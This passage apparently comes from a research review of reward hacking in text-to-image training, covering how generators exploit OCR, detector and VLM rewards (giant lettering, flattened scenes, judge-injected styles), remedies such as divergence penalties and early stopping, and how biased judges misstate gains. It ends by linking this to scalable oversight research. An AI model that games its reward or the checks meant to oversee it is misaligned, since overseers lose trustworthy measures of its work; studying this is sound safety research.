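| Training reward | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
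| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Every reward improved realism on the smaller model, so a reward that ignores distortion does not always make pictures less realistic. The larger model's pictures were more realistic to begin with, and both HPS and the detector made them less so. A narrow reward may therefore do more harm to a strong generator.

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every run but lowered aesthetic ratings, mainly in the runs that used HPS. The larger model's aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58 with HPS and stayed almost unchanged with the detector. One VLM supplied the reward and another the ratings, so the realism gain partly depends on defects that both can recognise. ArtifactReward also ranked about a fifth of the pairs wrongly, so some kinds of distortion could persist or spread without lowering the reward.

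### Lettering and objects that are easy to recognise

A text recogniser can accept malformed letters, but it can also reject lettering that people read easily. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show an image with correct but slanted text that the recogniser scored at 0.50. When they trained Flux.1-dev on the OCR reward with Liu and colleagues' method, the same prompt produced straight, very large lettering that scored 1.0 but crowded out much of the scene. In another example, a map turned into a giant banner. The running prompt would similarly produce a huge FRESH with the apples and the cup squeezed into a corner, since the OCR reward doesn't measure either.

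Training on the GenEval reward produced images that were nearly flat drawings. A detector can presumably outline and classify a simple, isolated shape more easily than an object in a cluttered scene. The evidence for this change and the change in letter size is limited to example images, with no measurements of letter size or background detail. A developer could track letter size by recording how much of each picture the recognised text covers.

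To find out what people thought of the results of OCR training, Wang, Chen and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of four images and asked them to choose the best in each set for text accuracy, fit to the prompt and quality. In each set, one image came from the model before OCR training, two came from versions trained with Liu and colleagues' method, and one came from a version trained with GDRO, Wang, Chen and colleagues' own method, which learns from images generated before training.

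| Version of Flux.1-dev | OCR reward | Chosen for fit to the prompt | Chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, stopped early | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, trained longer | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie between the trained versions | – | 13.8% | 7.1% |

On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were for a tie among the three trained versions. So people noticed little improvement in the lettering as the reward rose from 0.87 to 0.95, while the votes for quality fell by half. But with only 20 prompts, a difference of 0.08 in average accuracy might affect just a few pictures.

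GDRO reached a reward of 0.87 without losing votes for quality. It uses a pool of 16 images per prompt that the generator made before training, so it can reward huge lettering only if some of those images already contain it. For the same reason, it cannot learn from better images that the generator starts to produce during training.

Ratings from UnifiedReward, the VLM that scores whole images, partly matched the votes. In the longer OCR run, its style score fell from 3.26 to 3.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score for fit to the prompt fell from 3.26 to 3.12. In the GenEval run, style fell from 3.24 to 3.09, but fit to the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45. A prompt such as "a photo of two trains" mentions no scenery, so losing the scenery does not make the image less faithful. A developer who adds a second judge of faithfulness could therefore miss this exploit.

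### Scenery from the judge's rewritten prompts

A generator can also pick up a judge's habits from the text the judge writes. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* investigates a method in which a VLM checks each image with atomic questions and, if the image fails one, rewrites the prompt to stress what went wrong. The generator then learns to produce from the user's prompt what it would have produced from the rewritten one. If an image for "four brown monkeys" shows only three, the rewrite might ask for four monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. The judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, added an unrequested setting or lighting to 59–74% of its rewrites, depending on the generator.

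To measure how much of this the generator learns, the researchers told the judge to include one style in every rewrite. After the generator was trained, InternVL3.5-38B answered questions about each test image, such as "Is the scene lit by warm, golden sunset light?" The table gives InternVL's average probability of "yes" for the injected style.

| Generator and injected style | Before training | After training on the rewrites | After training on the correction only |
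|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sunset | 2.2% | 82.1% | 2.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, vintage film | 2.6% | 84.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, cold light | 13.4% | 87.3% | 14.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein, vintage film | 3.8% | 93.4% | 2.7% |

A score based on atomic questions can rise while the images change in ways the questions don't cover. Training FLUX.2-klein on the vintage-film rewrites raised its GenEval 2 score from 23.5 to 25.6. The score doesn't penalize the style because no question is about whether a picture looks like old film. Training on the correction only, without the style change, gave a lower score of 24.4.

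The last column of the table shows the paper's remedy, Hindsight Twins. It pairs each rewrite with a copy that describes the error instead, so that "four brown monkeys" becomes "three brown monkeys" and the log and the sunset stay the same. The generator trains towards

v(prompt) + 2λσ · [v(rewrite) − v(copy with the error)]

where v is the denoising direction that the generator predicts for a given text, σ is the noise level and λ sets the strength of the correction. Most of the shared scenery cancels in the subtraction, and the difference between four monkeys and three remains. Even a little of the scenery is enough to restore the habit. When the researchers added it back at a quarter of the correction's weight, the sunset rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 2.4% to 95.4%.

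With the ordinary judge, which had no instructions about style, training on full rewrites reduced the share of plain backgrounds in Stable Diffusion's images from 62% to 48%. The remedy, Hindsight Twins, raised it to 76%, and to 83% after nine rounds of training. Its images are more accurate but emptier, and the atomic questions don't penalise added or missing scenery.

These habits spread through rewritten prompts. A checklist reward made of the same judges' yes/no answers would have carried little of the injected style, because the judges with style instructions agreed with the judge without them on about 98% or more of the atomic questions about the same first-round images. Such a reward could still be biased, for instance if a VLM answered "yes" more often for brightly lit pictures.

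A separate test suggests that errors in a consistent direction do the most harm. The researchers replaced half of the judge's valid critiques with critiques written for other failed prompts. The GenEval 2 score fell only from 30.9 to 28.4, and no new style appeared. Mismatched critiques push the generator in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas a preference for sunsets pushes it the same way on every prompt.

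### Limiting the distance from the original model

Liu and colleagues' method restricts how much training can change the generator. Savani and colleagues write the quantity that it maximises at each denoising step as

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

Here A is the image's advantage, and ρ is the probability of the step under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated the image. Clipping ρ to a narrow range removes the incentive for a large change in a single update. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the term βD penalises the model's divergence D from its original version.

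Each step adds random noise of the same variance s² in both models, so the divergence is

D = |m − m₀|² / 2s²

where m and m₀ are the average next states that the two models predict. The penalty depends on how large a change is, whether the change corrects a miscount or enlarges the lettering. It helps to the extent that the exploit requires a larger change than the improvement does.

The penalty preserved image quality in Liu and colleagues' GenEval run, but results from GDRO, which has a similar penalty, show that the right strength can be hard to choose. With β = 6, the OCR reward approached 0.85 within about 100 steps, but image quality quickly deteriorated. β = 12 did better on both. On GenEval, β = 6 was better than 12, and training collapsed at β = 4. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that correcting a word requires a smaller change to the image than rearranging its objects. The running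 prompt requires both, so a penalty weak enough for the apples to be rearranged may also allow oversized lettering.

### Stopping early

Another remedy is to stop training before the damage outweighs the gain, which requires a measure of damage. Wang, Chen and colleagues combine the reward r with û, the average of UnifiedReward's scores:

corrected score = r(û − 3) + 0.2

The corrected score for the GenEval run excludes the score for fit to the prompt, because that score rises as the exploit gets worse. With Liu and colleagues' method, the corrected score peaked after about 100 GPU-hours and then fell, although the reward kept rising. After 340 GPU-hours, the reward had risen from 0.62 to 0.89, but the corrected score was back at its starting level of 0.46.

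A curve like this can warn a developer that something is going wrong, but the best stopping point depends heavily on the 3 in the formula. In the OCR run, the corrected score fell from 0.55 at step 160 to 0.48 at step 400. If the formula subtracted 2 instead of 3, step 400 would score slightly higher than step 160. UnifiedReward's scores alone cannot determine how much quality to give up for a better reading of the sign, so people have to compare saved copies of the model.

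Early stopping also keeps any damage already done. The version at step 160 had a reward of 0.87 but received about half as many votes for quality as the untrained model. Early stopping works better when the gains come before the losses. For example, in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's score alone. After 200 steps, that score had risen by 3.4%, and two preference scores had each fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP's score was up 7.3%, and the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%.

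### Adding more rewards

Adding a quality reward can reduce some flaws that the first reward ignores, but only those it measures, and it can introduce others. In Hong and colleagues' experiments with the larger Janus-Pro, combining HPS with the detector gave a realism score of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for HPS alone and 0.52 for the detector alone. The combination still produced oversaturated colours, which HPS encourages, and distorted objects, which neither reward reliably penalises.

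Rising averages can also hide a trade-off between rewards, with some images improving on one and others on another. Ba and colleagues check for this by counting the images that beat a baseline on every reward at once. With their own training method, 48% of images did so with two rewards and 17% with four. If each image had an independent 50% chance of improving on each reward, the figures would be 25% and 6%, so the improvement is real, but most images still got no better on at least one of the four rewards.

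Ba and colleagues also use a VLM to monitor the generated images. When it detects early signs of collapse, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint of the generator. They prepared the VLM with images showing how training on each reward first goes wrong, so someone has to let each reward fail once and collect the results, and the VLM could miss a new kind of failure. Ban and colleagues' veto has the same limitation, since it cancels the gain only from known exploits.

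### Narrow checks and whole-image scores

It is unclear whether narrow checks are easier to exploit than whole-image scores. Hong and colleagues trained the same generator on both kinds, and the closest comparison is between the detector and ORM, because both are meant to measure faithfulness. The two rewards gave tied scores on a similar number of the 202 pairs, and the detector ranked the defective image higher in 13 pairs and ORM in 14. Training on ORM, which judges the whole image, left the generator's pictures somewhat more realistic at both sizes than training on the detector did. But the two rewards come from different models with different training, so the gap may not be due to splitting the judgment into parts. Generators can also exploit UnifiedReward, another whole-image judge, by producing the dark style reported in Pref-GRPO.

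None of these studies includes a controlled comparison of overall marks and separate answers as rewards. Such a comparison would train one generator on each, using the same VLM and prompts, and have people look for new defects at several points in training. Huang and colleagues kept the VLM fixed when they compared VIEScore with question lists, but they compared benchmark results, which do not show how often each reward led to an exploit.

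Hard yes/no answers might limit exploitation, because a prompt stops changing the generator once all of its images pass every question. A preference score such as HPS can nearly always rank one image above another, so the prompt keeps changing the generator, which may partly explain why the HPS run collapsed. Using probabilities instead of hard answers removes the stopping point. If a VLM gives one correct image 0.95 and another 0.97, the gap can still become a full-sized advantage. Training would then favour whatever raises the VLM's probability, such as larger apples on an emptier table.

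## Judging the trained generator with checks it was not trained on

A generator can exploit its reward, so a developer needs other checks to judge the result of training, but those checks also make mistakes. Bhatnagar measured such mistakes while comparing single images from the GenEval-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with images that a VLM picked from sets of 16 generated by the untrained model.

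### One trained image against the best of 16

The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's templates, but none was in the training set. Of these, 258 combine familiar objects in harder ways, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 use objects outside the reward detector's vocabulary, such as a crown and a sunflower.

The picker, InternVL3.5-8B, answers one question about the whole prompt, as in VQAScore. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about each requirement and passes an image only if every answer is right. The detector judge applies GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector that was not used in training. This judge shares one component with the reward, the CLIP classifier that identifies colours.

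Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the number of images and the main test in a time-stamped plan. An image would count as correct only if both judges passed it. Under this rule, the picked images scored 9.3 points lower than single images from the trained generator. But they scored 2.0 points higher under the VLM judge alone, so Bhatnagar added human checks that were not in the plan.

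Three people made 6,371 labels over the whole study. They checked each image against a list of statements, such as "the laptop is green" and "the laptop is left of the pizza", and the image counted as correct only if every statement was true. The screen did not show which model had made the image. The two people who did most of the labeling agreed on 98 of 100 images in the first check.

That check used one picked image and one trained image for each prompt. The counts below follow from the percentages Bhatnagar reports.

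| Judged by | Picked images accepted | Trained images accepted | Picked minus trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 280 of 398 (70.4%) | 302 of 398 (75.9%) | −5.5 points |
| Detector judge | 237 (59.5%) | 280 (70.4%) | −10.8 points |
| VLM judge | 307 (77.1%) | 305 (76.6%) | +0.5 points |

The 95% interval for the human result runs from −10.3 to −0.8. A repeat with newly drawn images and a separate plan set in advance gave a human result of −6.5 points, compared with −10.3 from the detector judge and +3.5 from the VLM judge. The repeat is not fully independent, because 140 of its 398 selected images also appeared in the first check. Averaged over both checks, the detector judge overstated the gap by 4.5 points (0.6 to 8.4) and the VLM judge understated it by 8.0 (4.6 to 11.6). The VLM judge's error is better established because its interval lies further from zero.

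### How the two errors arise

Separating the images that people called correct from those they called wrong shows where each judge went astray.

| | Picked images | Trained images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to people | 280 | 302 |
| Correct and passed by the detector judge | 221 (78.9%) | 271 (89.7%) |
| Correct and passed by the VLM judge | 266 (95.0%) | 287 (95.0%) |
| Wrong, according to people | 118 | 96 |
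| Wrong but passed by the detector judge | 16 (13.6%) | 9 (9.4%) |
| Wrong but passed by the VLM judge | 41 (34.7%) | 18 (18.8%) |

People judged 22 more of the trained model's images correct than of the picked images. The detector judge rejected 59 correct picked images and 31 correct trained ones, which widened the trained model's lead to 50. It also passed seven more wrong picked images than wrong trained ones, which reduced the lead to 43 images, or 10.8 points.

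The VLM judge passed 287 correct images from the trained generator and 266 correct picked images, which preserved nearly all of the trained generator's real lead. But it also passed 41 wrong picked images and only 18 wrong trained ones, so the picked images finished ahead, 307 to 305.

A judge with the same error rates for both generators could not have produced either result. If it passes a share t of correct images and a share f of wrong ones, then

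measured gap = (t − f) · true gap

If t had been 0.95 and f had been 0.188 for both, the true gap of 5.5 points would have appeared as 4.2. Equal error rates make a gap look smaller. They cannot enlarge it, or reverse it as long as the judge passes correct images more often than wrong ones.

Unequal error rates also occur without a picker. For *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three of the paper's own authors counted objects and parts, such as chairs and the leaflets of a clover, in images from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. Every verifier set-up they tested gave a smaller difference between the two generators than the human counts did, by 7.5 to 25 points. When they added a third generator, Z-Image, all four set-ups they tried ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people. That reversal requires unequal error rates, whereas equal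 rates could explain some of the smaller difference between the first two generators.

### Colours that a detector-based check can read

Most of the detector judge's unevenness comes from prompts that ask for a colour. On the 167 such prompts in the first check, it passed 81.8% of correct trained images and 60.7% of correct picked ones. On the other prompts, the difference was 4.8 points. The cause is probably the CLIP colour classifier, which the trained model had learned to satisfy.

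Bhatnagar therefore replaced the shared classifier with SigLIP, which was trained elsewhere, and judged the same images again. The difference on colour prompts fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the repeat. (These figures differ slightly from the one above because they use the compressed copies that people saw.) The shared classifier can therefore explain only part of the unevenness. Larger objects do not explain it either, because the trained model draws smaller ones. Bhatnagar suggests that the model learned to produce colours that are easy to identify for any check that names the colour of each detected object, but has not tested this.

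The reward was an even worse judge. On the 258 prompts with familiar objects, it accepted 85.6% of the correct images from the trained generator but only 61.8% of the correct picked images. It put the gap between the two sets at 16.7 points, while people put it at 5.8. This supports the suspicion that part of the rise in the GenEval score came from images that the reward's own tools could read more easily.

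Most of the improvement was still real. In a later check, people accepted 58.0% of single images from the untrained model and 79.1% from the trained one, a gain of 21 points.

If a generator were trained on a VLM's answers, a VLM judge could be biased towards its images, as the detector judge was here, and a detector could be the more neutral judge. Bhatnagar's experiment doesn't test this because its reward came from a detector.

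### How picking hides a VLM's mistakes

The trained generator's images in this comparison are random draws, whereas a VLM chose each picked image over 15 others. Mistakes in the picked images therefore tend to be ones that VLMs overlook.

Suppose that none of 16 images for the running prompt has the apples to the left of the cup. In 15 the apples are clearly on the right, and in the last they are in front of the cup, which the picker accepts as "left". The picker chooses the last image, and a judge with the same weakness passes it. If 5% of all wrong images are misleading in this way, a batch of 16 wrong images contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The judge would therefore pass the picked image from such a batch 56% of the time, compared with 5% for an image chosen at random.

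Bhatnagar tried two more VLM judges. Idefics3-8B comes from another group and uses a Llama language model, while the picker and the original judge both use Qwen3 language models. Qwen3-VL-32B is four times as large as the original judge. The table gives the share of wrong images that each judge passed.

| Judge | Picked, first check | Trained, first check | Picked, repeat | Trained, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
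| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% | 40.9% | 6.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% | 35.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% | 35.7% | 7.9% |
| Detector judge | 13.6% | 9.4% | 16.5% | 6.7% |

All three VLMs answered the same list of separate questions, although the picker had used only one. Neither splitting the prompt nor using a larger model or one from another family prevented the shared mistakes. A stricter threshold hardly helped. When Bhatnagar raised the original judge's threshold from 0.5 to 0.82, the judge still passed 40.0% of the wrong picked images in the repeat.

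Splitting may still have reduced the problem, but no VLM judged these images with a single question for comparison. One possible sign of a benefit is that the detector judge accepted 64.0% of the images the Qwen judge picked using its separate questions, compared with 60.8% of those the original picker chose. The two pickers were different VLMs, however, so the questions may not be the reason for the difference.

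*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for a service that releases an image only if a verifier's score clears a threshold. Suppose 10% of the images generated for a hard prompt pass. The service then releases an image for that prompt 10% of the time with one try, but 81% of the time with up to 16 tries. Hard prompts therefore make up a larger share of the released images than they would with one try per prompt, and the image released for each prompt is no longer a random one of those that pass. As a result, a threshold that looked safe on single images can be too lenient when the service searches through several.

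The remedy is to run the whole search on held-out prompts and set the threshold using the images it would release. Risk here is one minus the geometric mean of a separate judge's answers. With FLUX.1-dev and up to 16 images for each GenEval 2 prompt, the average risk of released images was 0.310 with a threshold set on individual images and 0.162 with this method. A stricter threshold may leave more prompts without an image. The selector and the separate judge were both Qwen VLMs, so mistakes they share could make both risk figures too low.

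### Positions against everything else

The average gap of about six points comes from the 79 prompts that ask for a position, where people found the picked images 36.7 points behind the trained ones in the first check and 39.2 behind in the repeat. On the other 319 prompts, the picked images were 2.2 points ahead in the first check and 1.6 ahead in the repeat, differences that could be due to chance.

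Bhatnagar had people look through up to eight images per prompt from the untrained generator until they found a correct one, to test whether the picker or the generator was at fault. The table shows the share of prompts for which people accepted an image.

| | All prompts | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained image | 58.0% | 65.8% | 26.6% |
| Chosen from eight by the two automatic judges | 69.8% | 76.2% | 44.3% |
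| Chosen from eight by a person | 79.1% | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| One trained image | 79.1% | 75.9% | 92.4% |

When the prompt doesn't specify a position, the untrained model is limited mainly by the picker, because a person choosing from only three of its images could match one image from the trained model. When the prompt does specify a position, the untrained model often produced no correct image to pick. People accepted none of its eight images for 38 of the 79 prompts.

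The results for the person's choices may be somewhat inflated, because the labellers viewed each prompt's images one after another and stopped at the first they accepted. The untrained model therefore had up to eight chances of being wrongly marked correct, while the trained model had only one. This could affect the exact tie over all prompts, but it would make the trained model's lead on positions look smaller.

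The VLM judge missed most of that lead. On the position prompts, it put the picked images only 6.3 and 10.1 points behind in the two checks. A developer relying on it would have concluded that training added little beyond what picking could achieve. This error would have been largest for the skill that training improved most.

Training also works poorly on some kinds of prompts, which the average doesn't show. On prompts that ask for two numbers, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles", people accepted 36.7% of the picked images but only 18.3% of the trained ones. This may be because the training prompts asked for a number of only one kind of object.

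The split helps explain why Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found that an untrained model may eventually overtake its trained version as the number of images grows. Bhatnagar notes that Wang and Ying picked the best image with the evaluation metric itself. On prompts without a position, people who picked for themselves reached a similar result with a handful of images. On prompts with a position, even a very large number of images may not be enough. With 128 tries each, the trained model solved 20 of the 398 prompts that the untrained model did not, and the untrained model solved three that the trained model did not. Thirteen of the 20 asked for a position, and the untrained model solved only ten of the 20 in 1,024 tries.

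Training seems to affect the layout early in sampling. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first eight of 40 denoising steps and the untrained one for the rest. This kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept 30%.

### What these labels cannot settle

Two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human checks, and most images have only one label. All the prompts use the same templates as the training prompts, which may favour the trained model. People judged images from only one family of generator, but Bhatnagar also ran the automatic test on FLUX.1-dev and found a similar disagreement, with picked images 9.2 points behind under the detector judge and 0.3 points ahead under the VLM judge.

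The labels also cover only faithfulness. The trained and untrained models showed no difference in automatic aesthetic scores, but the trained model's images were less varied. Its 32 images of one prompt contained the equivalent of 3.1 clearly different pictures, compared with 4.3 for the untrained model. Neither a person nor a program can detect this loss of variety by judging one image at a time.

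New prompts can reveal damage that the training benchmark misses. The penalty for moving away from the original model did not affect the GenEval score. But on Bhatnagar's prompts, both automatic judges passed 68.5% of images from the model trained with the penalty and 58.1% from a public version trained without it. The two runs may have differed in other ways, such as length, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

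### An evaluation after training

A developer who has trained a generator on the questions about apples, cup and sign should first choose a judge that works differently from both the reward and any picker. A second VLM is a weak safeguard, as the Idefics3 result showed. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses two VLM judges and GenEval's detector. After training with feedback from a Qwen VLM, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 19.6 to 30.7 with a Qwen judge, from 35.4 to 47.9 with an InternVL judge, and from 67.3 to 74.1 on GenEval. The GenEval result is the most independent evidence of improvement, because the InternVL judge, like the model that gave the feedback, contains a Qwen language model.

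People then need to label the images used in the comparison. If a picker selected the images on one side, labels on random images will not show how often the judge accepts the picker's mistakes. Using more prompts also narrows the interval. Bhatnagar originally planned for labels on only 80 prompts, where the gap was −1.3 points, with an interval from −8.8 to +6.3. With 398 prompts the interval was about five points either way, and halving that would take roughly four times as many prompts.

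The evaluation should report results separately for each skill, with enough prompts for each. For the running prompt, the skills are numbers, colours, positions and lettering. The evaluation should also include prompts that combine them, because the trained model could count one kind of object but did badly with two.

Finally, the developer should report how often the judge passes correct images and how often it passes wrong ones, separately for each model. These rates make it possible to label some of the images and use the judge for the rest. If the judge passes a share p of a model's images, the share that people would accept is

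(p − f) / (t − f)

where t and f are the judge's pass rates for that model's correct and wrong images. With the VLM judge's rates from the first check, this gives about 70% for the picked images and 76% for the trained ones, as it must, because the rates come from the same labels. If the developer pools the rates for the two models, the formula gives about 73% for both, and the false tie remains. The correction also needs a good estimate of f. Using 30% for the picked images instead of 34.7% would raise their estimated accuracy by about two points, more than a third of the gap that people found.

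## Whether weak verifiers can supervise stronger generators

Training a generator on small checks applies an idea from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge. Jan Leike and colleagues set out one version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Where judging is still too hard, they propose recursive reward modelling, in which people first train helper systems on narrower tasks and then use them to judge the harder one. Their example is a system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person too long, but helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, which are all simpler tasks than writing a novel.

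*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, 2018) applies a similar idea to question answering. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round.

Image training uses only one level of such a scheme. A language model splits the prompt, verifiers answer the questions and a formula combines the answers. No person reads them, and the verifiers usually stay the same while the generator improves. For this to work, four things have to be true:

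- The request splits into parts without losing its meaning.
- A verifier can check each part reliably.
- The parts cover what the user cares about, including what the prompt leaves unsaid.
- Training finds the requested skill before it finds a flaw in the checks.

The prompt about the apples, the cup and the sign splits almost perfectly into separate questions, which makes it a convenient example but not a typical request. "A quiet kitchen the morning after a party" also yields questions about bottles and dirty plates, but an image could pass them all and still look like a busy restaurant.

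### What a detector taught about position

GenEval checks whether one object is left of another by comparing the centres of their bounding boxes. This does not test whether the scene makes sense, yet training on it raised the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images that pass GenEval's position prompts from 16% to 94%. Zhang and Liu investigated whether such training only makes the model's existing successes more frequent or also produces images that the model almost never drew before.

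They compared the two models' pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 images is correct. They also calculated how many images the untrained model must generate for the detector's top pick to match one image from the trained model.

| Task | pass@32 before training | pass@32 after training | Untrained images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
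| Two objects | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Attribute binding | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Position | 0.69 | 1.00 | more than 128 |

Zhang and Liu call the change in the first four rows sharpening, because the untrained model could already solve nearly all of these prompts and training made it succeed more often. They call the change in position unlocking, because even 128 images per prompt from the untrained model did not match one from the trained model. Attribute binding is a mixture of the two. Letting the detector choose from eight of the untrained model's images per prompt would recover 90% of the gain from training on the other five tasks, but only 41% on position.

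Results differ between tasks partly because some tasks left less room for improvement. On the first four, the untrained model solved 347 of 353 prompts at least once in 32 tries, so there were few new prompts it could learn to solve through training.

The results on individual prompts are more convincing. Before training, the model never solved 31 of the 100 position prompts in 32 tries each. After training, it solved those prompts 93% of the time, and it solved position prompts that it had previously solved nine to 16 times 95% of the time. On the other tasks, the trained model succeeded 31% of the time on prompts it had never solved before training and 93% of the time on those it had solved nine to 16 times. If training only multiplied existing successes, final success rates on position prompts should also have depended on the starting rates.

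The untrained model could often draw the objects in these 31 prompts but put them in the wrong places. Zhang and Liu generated 128 images per prompt. Both objects appeared in 28% of the untrained model's images, and only 5% of those had the right arrangement. After training, 98% did. For "a dog right of a tie", the untrained model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The trained model drew the dog and the tie apart from each other on a plain background, in nearly the same composition every time.

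"Never solved" means that none of 32 tries produced a correct image. In the larger sample, about 1.4% of the images for these prompts were correct, so training made a very rare success common. The same detector supplied the reward and judged all these images, but Bhatnagar's human labels confirm a large gain on position prompts.

### Why training can reach new prompts

Group-relative training can favour only images the generator has already drawn. In flow matching, the developer fixes in advance how much noise each training step adds, so the network controls the step's average direction but cannot add more noise when every attempt fails. If a prompt has success rate p, a group of G images contains no success with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. For a rate of 1.4% and groups of 24, as in the released model's training, that is about 71%. Most groups for such a prompt would therefore give the model no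 information about the arrangement.

Zhang and Liu's explanation is that prompts share one network, so a success on one can help another. To a first approximation, an update on prompt c changes the log-probability of producing a particular image for prompt c′ by

η · ∇log π(image | c′) · ∇J(c)

where η is the size of the update, π is the probability under the current model, J(c) is the expected reward on prompt c, and ∇ marks the direction in which changing the network's weights raises each quantity fastest. The change is positive if the two directions are similar. If the generator tends to ignore the word "left" whatever the objects are, a correction learned from a cup and a book should also help with a carrot and an orange.

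On this account, unlocking requires many prompts that fail for the same reason, some successes among them, and enough such prompts in training. Position prompts met all three conditions and made up 41% of those sampled for training. But Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the update directions are similar. The released model also cannot be used to separate the effect of a shared weakness from that of practising position more than any other skill.

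The generator draws a purple bear as a toy because of how it interprets one word. Training on other prompts does not push the generator to change that interpretation, and the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the change. The version trained without the penalty drew an animal instead, but it also gave every picture the same pale background. Its success rate on "a white sandwich" was 3%, compared with 84% for the version with the penalty.

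### Learning to place unfamiliar objects

To see when the new successes appear, Zhang and Liu trained their own version on position prompts alone. They used 60 of the detector's 80 object classes in training and held out the other 20. The table gives success rates on test prompts, including those the untrained model never solved in 32 tries.

| Training images | Both objects familiar, all prompts | Both familiar, never solved before | Both objects held out, all prompts | Both held out, never solved before |
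|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 23% | 31% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

Over the first 26,000 images, training helped about as much as drawing one extra image, and success on the hardest prompts barely changed. Success on those prompts then rose much faster if both of a prompt's objects had appeared in training. Having trained on the exact prompt made no difference. Among the prompts with familiar objects, success reached 53% after 78,000 images for both the nine prompts that had never appeared in training and the 50 that had.

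The generator therefore seems to learn placement partly object by object, although some of the skill transfers. This was one small run on a single GPU, and the two never-solved groups had only 13 and 17 prompts. The run stalled after 78,000 images for unknown reasons. It does not show how far transfer would go with more training.

Training can find a flaw in the verifier before it teaches the generator a skill. A rising reward early in a run may not mean that the generator has learned anything new, and an exploit that takes 20,000 images to find would appear before the generator learned to position objects correctly. The released model gained this skill, but its images also became less varied. Zhang and Liu measured how much eight images of the same prompt differed, and on position prompts the difference fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Part of that fall is unavoidable, since wrong arrangements vary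 more than right ones. But the images also share identical layouts on plain backgrounds, which the prompts did not require and the detector does not penalise.

### Exact checks on simple shapes

If a verifier's mistakes are the main problem, one solution is to train on pictures that a program can check without a learned model. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with circles, squares and triangles in eight colours on plain backgrounds. A program finds the pixels of each colour, joins neighbouring pixels into objects, and classifies each object's shape from its outline. Other programs compare counts, sizes and positions.

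The prompts can combine many requirements, and some combinations are impossible, such as A containing B, B containing C and C containing A. To avoid these, the prompt writer first lays out a scene and lists every statement that is true of it. It then chooses some of those statements for the prompt, so at least one correct picture always exists.

Most checks give partial credit. For "left of", the program subtracts the average horizontal position of the first group of shapes from that of the second to get a distance δ. The credit is

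q = min(1, max(0, δ/m))

where m is the required distance. Moving the shapes halfway to the required separation earns half the credit, while GenEval's reward gives nothing for position until the arrangement is right. The full reward is a weighted sum of such credits, multiplied by a penalty that discourages the generator from satisfying one easy requirement and ignoring the rest.

Such programs can detect failures in generators far more capable than they are. On 720 of the hardest prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst met every requirement only 21.4% of the time. Other generators also did poorly on requirements about whole groups, such as drawing twice as many of one shape as another.

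Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 100,000 easy prompts, each with at most one kind of requirement, such as counts or positions. Its success rate on a separate set of 10,000 shape prompts rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. Training on prompts as complex as the test prompts raised it to 46.6%.

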